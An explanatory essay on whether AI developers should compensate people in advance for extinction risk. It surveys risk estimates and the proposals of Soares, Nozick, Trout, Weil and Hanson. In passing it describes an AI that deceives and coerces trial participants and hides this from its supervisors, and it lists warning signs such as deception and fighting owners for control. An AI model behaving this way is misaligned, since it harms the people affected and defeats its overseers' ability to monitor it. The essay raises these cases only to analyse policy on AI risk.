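# Paying People in Advance for Exposure to Catastrophic AI Risk

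## Paying for a risk instead of a harm

Ex ante compensation is money people receive for bearing a risk, before anyone knows whether harm will follow. Ex post compensation is money victims receive after harm occurs. Courts mostly award ex post compensation for accidents, and it usually works tolerably well. Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone argue that ex post compensation cannot work in that case, and that the companies building it therefore owe money now to all the people they put at risk.

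A painter who works on a high bridge might earn three dollars an hour more than a colleague who paints houses. Everyone on the bridge crew gets this hazard pay every week, whether or not they ever fall, and they keep it if the job ends without an accident. The premium depends on how likely a fall is, how bad it would be, and how much extra the painter would need to choose the bridge over houses. Because the premium reflects that choice, economists use it as evidence of the price people put on danger.

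A driver who runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg pays on a different basis. A court orders him or his insurer to pay her hospital bills and lost wages, plus something for the pain. The amount depends on the injury, so she would have received nothing if she had braked in time, and the other people on the crossing receive nothing even though he endangered them too. Nobody asked the cyclist beforehand how much she would have accepted to take the risk.

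Exposure means being subject to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The painter's premium pays him for exposure, while the cyclist receives damages because his leg was actually broken. The painter may well be paid twice, because if he falls, his employer's insurance will usually cover his treatment too. With ordinary dangers, a payment afterwards can therefore make up some of the difference when the payment beforehand was too small or never came.

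A payment counts as ex ante compensation only if the person at risk receives it while it is still uncertain whether the harm will occur. If a driver pays his insurance premium in January and breaks a cyclist's leg in a crash in June, the insurance money paid to the cyclist is ex post compensation, because she receives it only after the injury.

### Why payment afterwards fails for extinction

Ex post compensation requires someone to pay, someone to receive the money, and a court that can enforce payment. After an ordinary death, the victim can't be compensated, so courts let the family sue. Extinction would leave no payer, no court, and no family to receive the money.

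Liability can fail to deter even harms far smaller than extinction. Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages it might owe and so is not deterred by them. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, so a precaution that removed the risk for $200,000 a year would be well worth it for society. But even if a court awarded the full $1 billion, the firm could lose only its $10 million. Its own expected loss from lawsuits is therefore $10,000 a year, far less than the precaution would cost, so it will skip the precaution.

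Even a very wealthy company could not cover the damages from a catastrophe. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, was heading for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. If an accident killed one percent of humanity, about 80 million people, that would leave $25,000 for each death, even if the company's shares kept their whole value, which they would not. Any firm can expect to pay no damages for human extinction. Its managers would have a reason to be careful because they would die too, but that reason covers only their own lives and leaves out roughly eight billion others.

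Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem". When a possible loss is too big for private insurers, governments have usually acted as insurer of last resort, as the United States did for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Trout notes that this doesn't work for an existential risk, because a government would be as judgment-proof as a company.

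The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make payment after the fact work for catastrophic risks. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm of a kind correlated with much larger, uninsurable ones. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens, while courts can still enforce payment. Trout has several objections. Punitive damages have never served this purpose, and American courts might find that the new use violates the Due Process Clause of the Constitution. Suitable small harms may be hard to find. Judges and juries would have to guess at the correlation case by case, and a company facing such erratic awards might decide to spend its money on good lawyers rather than safety. One could add that the proposal works only if a smaller accident comes before the catastrophe, since otherwise no court would have a case in which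 to award the damages.

### How large people say the risk is

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, that is slightly more than 1% a year. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that extinction or something about as bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees were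 more concerned. Nolan noted that Marks was speaking for himself, not the company.

Critics suspect that AI companies talk this way to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would benefit the leading firms. This charge is weak against Coxon, who left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is harder to dismiss for people who stayed, though telling the public that your employer has no plan for its most dangerous product seems unlikely to attract investors.

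Hubinger's number was not new either. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed it alongside a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, and a figure of up to 20% from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Nolan reported that in a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

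Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks these estimates are far too gloomy. He considers every such figure a wild guess, but his own guess, quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, is that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The same article gives safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the probability as 99.99%.

These forecasts concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. Assessments of the models that existed in the summer of 2026 are much milder. Anthropic, in its *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its own models as low. It had previously rated the risk "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, then checked the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in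 Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave "low" as their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. In November, METR reviewed a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research, with much wider access to the company's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

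The risk from the models of July 2026 can be low even if the chance of extinction by 2036 is 10%, but the size of a payment depends heavily on which risk it covers. On METR's view, a developer would owe people comparatively little for the systems it runs today. On Hubinger's, it would owe far more if the payment covered the whole attempt to build superintelligence. "Low" is also hard to convert into a payment. Chances of one in ten thousand and one in a million might both be called low, but with eight billion lives at stake they amount to 800,000 and 8,000 expected deaths.

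All of these are judgments, not measured frequencies. A car insurer can count crashes per million miles, but humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody would be left to record it if it did. Surveys of researchers only measure opinions. Hinton himself says that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reported. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent at best, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests.

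Some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Survivors could, in principle, collect damages afterward, so an estimate that includes outcomes with survivors overstates the part of the risk that only advance payment could cover. The same person can also describe the risk quite differently on different occasions. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), reports in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that when Amodei was asked on television in September 2026 whether AI could kill all humans, the closest he came to an answer was calling the chance that things go wrong "not all that high". Whether 25% is "not all that high" depends on what risks one is used to. Axios pointed out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from an airplane or a nuclear reactor.

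### Four flows of money

Suppose a developer pays $8 billion, about a dollar for each person alive, because of the danger it creates. What the money can achieve depends on where it goes, and arguments about "making AI companies pay" often fail to distinguish between four possible destinations.

The developer could send everyone their dollar. Of the four, only this is plainly ex ante compensation, since the money goes to the people exposed to the risk. Calls for "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would pay everyone they endanger, are proposals of this kind. The payments make AI safer only if the total is large enough to change what the developer does. Their purpose is to compensate people for bearing the risk while they are alive to spend the money.

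Or the $8 billion could go to a government, as a charge on the developer. Trout proposes a similar scheme, in which developers of large models would have to pay a fee for each training run based on experts' estimates of the risk. He recommends that the government spend the proceeds on safety research. A fee that rises with the risk makes recklessness expensive even where no court could ever collect damages, so it directly addresses the judgment-proof problem. Trout presents it as a way to turn large, uncertain ex post costs into manageable, certain ex ante ones, but "ex ante" here refers only to the developer's costs. A farmer in Kenya would be safer if the scheme worked, but would receive no money for the risk that remained.

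With a fund for later victims, the developer pays the $8 billion into an account now, and the account pays people who can show, after a disaster, that AI harmed them. Like the driver's insurance premium, the money is collected early but provides ex post compensation. Such a fund could do a lot of good after a catastrophe with survivors, since the cash would be there even if the company had collapsed. It would be worthless against extinction, whatever its size. Paying in early also doesn't guarantee more care. The American government has charged nuclear operators for indemnity, its promise to cover their liability, by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed figure. Trout observes that this gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once it was built.

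Last, the $8 billion might be a share of AI's profits. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei lists Anthropic's contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund among the company's costly commitments. The size of such a gift depends on how the business does, so a careless company with a popular product would give more than a careful one whose product nobody bought, and a company that endangered everyone and then went bankrupt would give nothing. A share of profits can still serve as ex ante compensation if the company offers it to people in return for bearing the risk, rather than only out of generosity, and pays it before the outcome is known.

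The same money can sometimes both deter developers and compensate the people at risk, as when a government collects a charge and distributes it to everyone. But the two purposes may require different amounts. A charge meant to deter should equal the harm the developer can expect to cause, while a payment meant to satisfy the people at risk has to reach the amount they would accept, which for some of them may be much higher.

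People hold four competing views on what the builders of dangerous AI owe. Some think the builders must pay everyone exposed before they go ahead. Others think the builders should face a charge that matches the risk, and that who receives the money matters less. People who rely on the Kaldor-Hicks test ask only whether those who gain from AI could compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay that compensation. A fourth group thinks no payment makes it permissible to gamble with everybody's life.

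Much of the disagreement is about whether exposure to a risk is itself a loss. If a person who was in danger and came through unharmed has lost nothing, it is hard to see what an advance payment would be for, although a charge might still make sense as a deterrent. If exposure is a loss, somebody has to price it, and some people may not accept any amount. It is also unclear whether a danger that would kill everyone together calls for a different sum from the same danger spread over separate accidents. Nuclear liability funds, hazard pay and payments to towns that agree to host nuclear waste offer some evidence of what paying people to accept danger achieves. They also raise the question of whether it is fair to make such offers to people poor enough to need them. Another question is who could fund payments to some eight billion people.

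## The view that everyone exposed must be paid first

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Writing as So8res (2023), in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, he argued that AI companies should have to pay every person they endanger, in advance, for permission to take the risk. He had in mind libertarians, who want governments to do little beyond protecting people and property, and who might see the call to shut down AI as an attack on free enterprise. Soares thinks free-market principles already give everyone a claim against the companies.

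### Apocalypse insurance

Suppose your neighbor opens a factory that fills the air with lead dust and endangers your child. A libertarian can insist that the neighbor pay for the damage instead of banning the factory or putting up with the dust. If the bill is high enough, the neighbor will find another metal or a way to contain the dust without being ordered to.

This works only if the neighbor can pay. Soares imagines a hundred people who each run a 1% risk of causing damage worth ten times what they own. If each puts a tenth of their wealth into a pool, the pool can pay for one accident, which is the expected number. Two could happen, so a real insurer would charge more. Someone who takes the same risk without cover keeps the profit if things go well and leaves the neighbors with the loss if they don't. Soares calls this "theft with extra steps", and thinks that whoever stops thieves should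 also stop people from taking risks they can't cover.

This view relies heavily on the comparison with theft. A thief always leaves someone with less, but a person who gambles with other people's safety and gets lucky may leave everyone as they were. Calling that person a thief makes sense only if being exposed to the danger is itself a loss.

When Soares made this argument in person, people repeatedly objected that insurers pay only after the event. Any insurer would sell Alice a cheap policy against her destroying the world, because nobody would be left to file a claim. Soares agrees, and concludes that each endangered person must be paid right away for the risk of an apocalypse. One reader replied that a payment made in advance isn't insurance. The reader is right about the word, because Soares is describing a price for permission. It is closer to the bridge painter's hazard pay than to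 a driver's policy, although the painter, unlike the endangered people, chose to take the risk.

The model is therefore a trade. If an airline would pay $50 to fly over your house, and you would accept the tiny risk of a crash for $5, any price in between leaves you both better off. Soares reminds readers who insist they would never sell that planes already fly over them and could fall on them. This is good evidence that people tolerate tiny risks, usually without being paid, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a 10% chance of death. Soares himself stresses that the risk from AI is large and that permission would be expensive.

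Soares would set the premium at roughly the chance that the company destroys the world, multiplied by the value of everything humanity could otherwise have gone on to do. A developer that halved its risk would halve its bill. This would fix the judgment-proof problem, because the $10 million firm that skipped a $200,000 precaution would owe $1 million every year until it removed the risk, whether or not an accident happened. Companies short of cash could borrow against the profits they expect if the technology works.

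However, this formula and the idea of a trade may not give the same amount. A trade depends on what people alive today would accept. The formula multiplies the risk by the value of humanity's whole future, so it also counts people who don't exist yet, and it is unclear who should receive their share of the money. Soares lists future people among his open questions, along with how to measure the risk.

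### Nozick on crossing a boundary and paying for it

The philosopher Robert Nozick worked through much of this half a century earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He wanted to show that a minimal state could exist without violating anyone's rights. Such a state has to stop people from enforcing their own rights by force, because private justice endangers bystanders. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought this ban was necessary, but that the people it restricts were owed compensation. He therefore needed a general account of when someone may impose or forbid a risk if they pay compensation.

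Nozick pictures a line around each person that marks off what others may not do to them. He asks whether crossing the line is forbidden, or whether people may cross it if they pay compensation. He defines "full compensation" as enough to leave the person no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. This is the lowest price the person could reasonably have agreed to.

Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 to impose some risk on you, and the least you would take is $100, which economists call your willingness to accept. Full compensation gives you $100 and leaves the company with the entire $900 gain. If the company had needed your agreement first, you might have held out for $500. Nozick called the price that bargaining would have produced "market compensation". He saw no reason why one side should get the whole benefit of an exchange, and thought the best way to discover the market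 price was to let the two sides negotiate. By this reasoning, a payment that just offset the danger from AI would be too low, because the developer would keep all of a possibly enormous gain without asking anyone.

His other main argument against a "cross and pay" rule is that it would make people afraid. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll give you $2,000," he will spend the month afraid. If the stranger then picks someone else, he gets nothing for the month of worry. Under a rule that lets people attack each other and pay afterwards, everyone lives with this fear and only the victims receive money. Nozick concluded that a society may ban such acts outright. He didn't think the argument covered every act, because few people would be afraid if they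 were warned that someone might borrow their car next month and compensate them fully.

Nozick considers whether the stranger could pay everyone he frightens, and answers that almost nobody could afford to. He adds that people would worry about threats they hadn't heard of, though he concedes that this remaining fear might be too weak to justify a ban. So his argument from fear is an objection to a system that pays only victims, and a much weaker objection to one that pays everyone in danger. Paying only for fear would also give an odd result for AI, because developers would owe the most to people who read the news and nothing to people who have never heard of extinction risk and so don't fear it.

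Nozick also rejects forbidding every boundary crossing that the other person hasn't agreed to, even if paying afterwards is unsatisfactory. Sometimes prior agreement is impossible, because nobody can know in advance who the victim will be or because the victim is keeping six months of monastic silence. A ban would also mean punishing every accident, which would make ordinary life frightening.

Risk gives Nozick the most trouble. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny violates someone's rights, but it is unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance of taking the penny does too. If it doesn't, the violation must begin at some higher probability, and Nozick admits that he can't find a principled place to draw the line. He is left with three ways to treat a risky act. A society can ban it, allow it if the actor pays whoever gets hurt, or allow it if the actor pays everyone at risk, hurt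 or not.

Paying everyone at risk in advance is called ex ante compensation, and Nozick saw much merit in it. He compares it with an idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let each other impose the normal dangers of life, such as accepting others' driving in return for being able to drive. Nozick thought explicit payment would be fairer, because a child killed by a car never got to impose any risks in return. But millions of people would have to keep track of tiny debts to millions of others, and he thought this might make the fairest arrangement impractical.

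AI differs from driving on both counts. A handful of companies impose the risk, so there are few payers to track, although there are billions of people to pay. And the people exposed impose almost no risk in return. A farmer in Kenya does nothing that endangers the staff of an AI laboratory in San Francisco, so he gains very little from Fried's bargain.

Nozick also thought that death strengthened the case for advance payment. He wrote that if no sum can make up for being killed, the next best thing might be to pay everyone who runs the risk. He suggested that payment after the fact could achieve the same result. The law could require payment to the estates of people who die, and each person could sell the right to that payment to a company while alive. Buyers would pay up to the expected value, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 million payment would sell for at most $500. This wouldn't work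 for extinction, because the company that bought the rights couldn't collect.

Other libertarians have never accepted Nozick's treatment of rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step, and that Nozick quietly relied on restricted natural rights instead of absolute ones. Warren says virtually all natural-rights theorists accept a different justification for crossing someone's boundaries, "clearheaded and informed consent". On a strict reading, then, money matters only as a way of getting people to agree. A company that mailed everyone a check without asking would still be crossing their boundaries. But if everyone must agree, one refusal could stop the whole project.

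Murray Rothbard, the economist who led the anarchist side of the libertarian movement, would have made the opposite objection. A LessWrong reader of Soares's post quoted his rule that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may act against it, because vague fears about the future could excuse any tyranny. The reader also noted that Walter Block, another libertarian, considers the risks from nuclear power legitimate. On these views, AI companies would owe nothing until they hurt someone. The reader took this as a flaw in the theory of rights, which seems fair, since the theory would forbid stealing a pin but permit imposing a substantial chance of killing everyone.

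### The bill, and the promise to pay later

In the comments, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of apocalypse insurance. He used a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, a forecast by superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. He valued the world at twenty times its annual output of about $100 trillion, or $2 quadrillion. Multiplying that by 0.38% gives $7.6 trillion, or about $100 billion a year over the 77 years then left in the century. Divided among eight billion people, that is roughly $12 each per year.

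Alexander called this a vast underestimate because it puts no value on human life beyond economic output. He was also uneasy about the method, because by the same arithmetic anyone with more than a 1-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. He wasn't sure whether that was absurd or whether he had poor intuitions about such small numbers.

The total payment depends even more on the forecast than on the value assigned to the world. With Evan Hubinger's forecast of 10% over ten years, the same method gives $20 trillion a year, which is about $2,500 per person and 200 times Alexander's total. The lower forecast is also open to doubt, because superforecasters in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and it did so in 2025.

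Alexander's more damaging objection was about how a company might pay. Suppose OpenAI announced that after building superintelligence it would keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the rest. It could then cover its premium by offering humanity 91% instead of 90%. The extra 1% is surely worth more than $100 billion, so on paper everyone would have been paid fairly, but nobody would have any more money and the danger would be unchanged. If regulators refused such promises, however, they might block a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia.

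Soares anticipated part of this. He would let companies pay with some of the value they create, but he doubted that the universe was theirs to give away. He also asked whether they should borrow only against gains that wouldn't happen without them. That limit would shrink the loophole considerably. If a safer group could deliver the same utopia five years later, the reckless company could borrow only against the value of having it five years sooner.

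A promised share might count as advance payment if people could sell it for cash today, as in Nozick's scheme for the right to be compensated after death. Optimists would buy the shares from pessimists, and the price would show what the promise was worth. If buyers doubted that anyone could make a superintelligent company keep its promise, the price might be close to zero.

Soares agreed in the comments that the proposal was underspecified. He said he was making two theoretical points: that risking other people's lives and property without being able to pay is an indirect form of theft, and that when the risk is of everyone dying, the premium has to go to individuals beforehand.

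### Who decides what the risk is?

Another commenter doubted that anyone could write the contract. For a Bayesian, a probability expresses one person's belief given what they know, so there is no neutral figure for the contract to use. A frequentist would need a record of past cases, and there is none. Soares suggests that society could estimate the risk with large prediction markets, in which people bet real money. But traders who correctly bet on extinction couldn't collect their winnings, so the market price would probably be too low.

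This objection is less serious for a true trade than for an official charge, because someone has to choose a single probability only when an authority sets one price for everyone. Two people can agree on the price of a house while disagreeing about whether the market will crash. Each person could likewise name their own price for bearing AI risk, based on their own beliefs. Yann LeCun might sell his permission cheaply, while Roman Yampolskiy might not sell at all.

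A commenter who called himself a practical libertarian worried about that authority. He favored a short list of clear prohibitions because governments tend to expand their powers. Apocalypse insurance would make companies pay for harm that officials think they are going to cause, and officials could use the same discretion against all kinds of harmless activity. He thought some version could probably work if there were a way to estimate the danger that most people found reasonable, but that this was a long way off. Another critic complained that anyone who wants to restrict your freedom can make up an externality, and gave the example of banning gay sex because God might send a hurricane. A defender of Soares replied that courts can tell real harms, such as pollution, from invented ones. That reply is persuasive about hurricanes but less so about AI, where well-informed people still disagree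 about whether the danger exists.

The economist Robin Hanson tries to avoid estimating the chance of doom. In *Foom Liability* he assumes that for every AI that improves itself rapidly and kills everyone ("foom"), there would be many near misses that do less damage. Developers would be liable for these whether or not they had been careful, and would have to carry insurance. The damages would be *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>, where *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed, among them deception, self-improvement and fighting the owner for control. If *H* and *M* are $10 million each and *F* is 2, an accident with five warning signs would cost the developer $640 million. People who disagree about the chance of doom could still agree on this formula. But like Gabriel Weil's punitive damages,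 Hanson's scheme pays nothing unless a smaller accident comes first.

A premium of this kind would also fail to cover a danger that one commenter described, in which AIs gradually become better than people at every job and outbid them for land and energy. Humans end up with nothing, even though nobody crosses anyone's boundary. Another commenter proposed giving everyone alive a tradable share of the universe now. The first commenter expected that smarter machines would soon talk people out of their shares, much as loan sharks take advantage of borrowers.

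### What Soares recommends

Soares offers apocalypse insurance as a principle. He doesn't expect anyone to adopt it and doubts that the world could organize it. He would like society to tell AI companies to pay or shut down, and to refuse to trade with any that did neither. He cites a figure that 93% of the people working on the problem see at least a 10% chance of AI destroying a large part of the future's value. He thinks premiums based on such estimates would be enough to stop the companies.

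Since he doesn't believe the world can coordinate in this way, he advocates, as a last resort, a global halt to AI development enforced by an alliance of states. He points to nuclear weapons as a case where states have cooperated successfully, although he doesn't expect that to happen here. He discussed a ban on the race to superintelligence again in an interview with Rutt, *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*.

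States might then owe the companies compensation for stopping them. Nozick thought that people sometimes deserve compensation when they are banned from a risky activity. In his example, an epileptic who may not drive loses something almost everyone else has and may never have hurt anyone, so the people made safer by the ban should help pay for taxis. But he didn't think a manufacturer deserved compensation for losing its most profitable process if that process endangered the neighbors and the manufacturer had other ways to make a living. An AI company that can still sell its existing models seems much more like the manufacturer.

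## The view that developers should be charged, whoever receives the money

The $10 million firm that skipped a $200,000 precaution would buy it at once if someone charged it $1 million a year for the risk. It would do so whether the money went to the neighbors, went to the tax office or was destroyed, because the firm loses the same amount in each case. People who want to charge AI developers for the harm they can expect to cause rely on this reasoning.

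Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a deal an externality, and a charge equal to that cost a Pigouvian tax. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion. The company would take this bet even though the expected loss is larger than its expected gain, but a charge of $80 billion would make it turn the bet down.

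Developers' fear of dying in a catastrophe may not remove the need to charge them. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this fear does nothing to slow a race. Suppose two companies each believe that if they wait, the other will launch an equally dangerous system. Waiting would save neither, so each compares only the prize for coming first with the prize for coming second. The harm from the catastrophe is the same either way, so it cancels out, however large it is. A liability that falls only on the company that launches would change the comparison, but in Tan's two-player model it has to reach twice the harm to one player, because the catastrophe harms both. This result assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that the rival won't wait. If a company could persuade its rival to wait, fear would give it much more reason to hold off.

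### A fee for every training run

Trout's indemnity program would charge developers a fee for each large training run. A government agency, perhaps the Department of Homeland Security, would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a yearly survey of experts would estimate how likely they are. If the agency put the harm from a disaster at $1 trillion and the experts gave a run a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing it, the fee would be $100 million. For a larger run with a 1-in-2,000 chance, the fee would be $500 million.

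Experts may not answer honestly, and nobody can check their answers against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted.

Suppose 100 experts in the survey say whether a training run has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. They typically predict that 25 will say yes, but 40 do. An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so "yes" earns ln(40/25), or about 0.47. "No" was predicted to get 75 answers but got 60, so it earns ln(60/75), or about −0.22. At $10,000 a point, each expert who said yes gains $4,700 and each who said no loses $2,200. In the full method, experts also earn points for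 predicting the others' answers accurately.

Experts do best by answering honestly because people take their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high expects that others have noticed the same warning signs, and that people who missed them will underestimate how many say "yes". She therefore thinks "yes" is the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. An expert who believes the risk is low reasons the same way about "no". This works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest too.

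The method can pay people as soon as the survey closes, which a prediction market on extinction can't do. But the Truth Serum only gets people to report what they believe. If most experts share a mistake, they will honestly report it and set the wrong fee. Trout says the studies so far fit the theory but more tests are needed.

Developers would take part in the survey because they know the most about their own systems, but a $4,700 reward won't persuade a company to admit a danger when it faces a $100 million fee. Trout suggests either raising the rewards enormously or ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The second option seems cheaper, but it gives developers a reason to exaggerate the danger, since their answers would still raise their rivals' fees. Trout's better protection is to have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. He would also fine collusion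 and reward whistleblowers.

A fee based on the size of a run has the same weakness that Trout finds in the old nuclear fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power. Two companies that train equally large models would pay the same even if only one took safety seriously. Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, told Filan that a government can tax carbon dioxide by the ton because every ton does about the same damage, but that two AI models of the same size can pose very different risks. Trout mentions individualized fees, which could solve this if the experts knew enough about each company's safety work to tell the companies apart.

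Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a matching formula called Quadratic Financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds money to each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If four developers give a project $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the project receives (√4)² = $4 million, and the government adds nothing.

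The formula favors research that helps many companies, because that is the research they are most likely to underfund. Each company would pay for the benefit to itself and hope that the others covered the rest. The obvious way to cheat is to pose as several companies. One company posing as four could turn $4 million into $16 million. Companies could also agree to back each other's favorite projects, which seems a serious danger in an industry with only a handful of leading developers. Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need defenses against both.

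Most of the money would therefore go back to the industry that paid it. Companies would still have an incentive to be careful, as long as paying a higher fee didn't get them more research money. But this arrangement shows that the view hardly requires anyone to pay the people at risk.

### Damages for near misses

Weil would rather wait to charge developers until a system has done some harm, because a failure reveals how dangerous the system was. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue.

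Ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the court also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. The court adds the $2 billion as punitive damages in the trial case, and each participant receives another $20 million.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the general formula for a plaintiff's punitive damages as *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>). Here *N* is the expected cost of disasters too large for anyone to pay for, and *C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub> is the plaintiff's share of the harm that courts can compensate. In the drug trial, *N* is $2 billion and each plaintiff's share is one hundredth, which gives $20 million.

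The last fraction reflects how much preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. If the average for all the harms the system does, *E*<sub>A</sub>, is 0.5, the plaintiff gets $8 million instead of $20 million. Damages would be higher for a harm whose prevention reduced the catastrophic risk more.

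This fraction is part of Weil's answer to Trout's worry that companies will spend money on lawyers instead of safety because they can learn so little from the awards about what to fix. A company that makes small accidents rarer without making catastrophe less likely would pay less in ordinary damages but as much as before in punitive damages. Weil admits that a company that eliminated small accidents altogether would pay no punitive damages, because it would never be sued.

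Weil also concedes much of the legal objection. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are many times the actual harm. The award in the drug trial is 200 times the harm. Weil told Filan that courts probably won't change these rules on their own, and he would prefer a statute. A statute would also warn companies in advance, which should make a due process challenge easier to answer.

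Weil is less worried about juries having to guess the risk. He points out that any policy on AI risk needs such a guess, and that regulators have to make theirs before anyone has seen the system fail. Companies respond to what they expect to pay, so errors matter little if juries guess too high about as often as too low. This seems right for random errors, but juries could easily share a bias. They might ignore dangers that sound like science fiction, or punish any company that frightens them.

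Trout also doubts that there will be enough suitable small harms. Weil replies that none have to happen, as long as companies expect them. A company that fears a $2 billion award may be so careful that it never has to pay one. But the award has to grow as near misses become less likely. If the company thought there was only a 10% chance of something like the drug trial happening first, a $2 billion award would deter it about as much as a certain award of $200 million. To deter it as much as a certain $2 billion award, the court would have to award $20 billion, and Weil says that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. The scheme therefore works best for systems that fail often and visibly before they become very dangerous. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that it wouldn't work well if developers expected warning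 shots to be rare.

Liability also doesn't cover some indirect harms. Suppose Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, OpenAI rushes to stay ahead, and OpenAI's system then hurts people. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable, even though publishing the model made the race more dangerous.

Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* proposes an earlier version of the same idea, with a formula that multiplies damages for each warning sign. The drug trial arguably had three: the AI acted as an agent, it deceived people, and its owners monitored it poorly. With *M* at $10 million and *F* at 2, as before, the company would owe $160 million, less than a tenth of what Weil would charge.

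Hanson chose a fixed formula to leave judges and juries less discretion. Weil told Filan that the formula would still leave them plenty, because an AI can be "sorta kinda self-improving", and he saw no good reason to weight every sign equally. He would accept a simple formula that tracked the risk well, if someone found one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about extinction from AI, said Hanson's scheme might help if it were enforced worldwide.

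### Putting capital at risk

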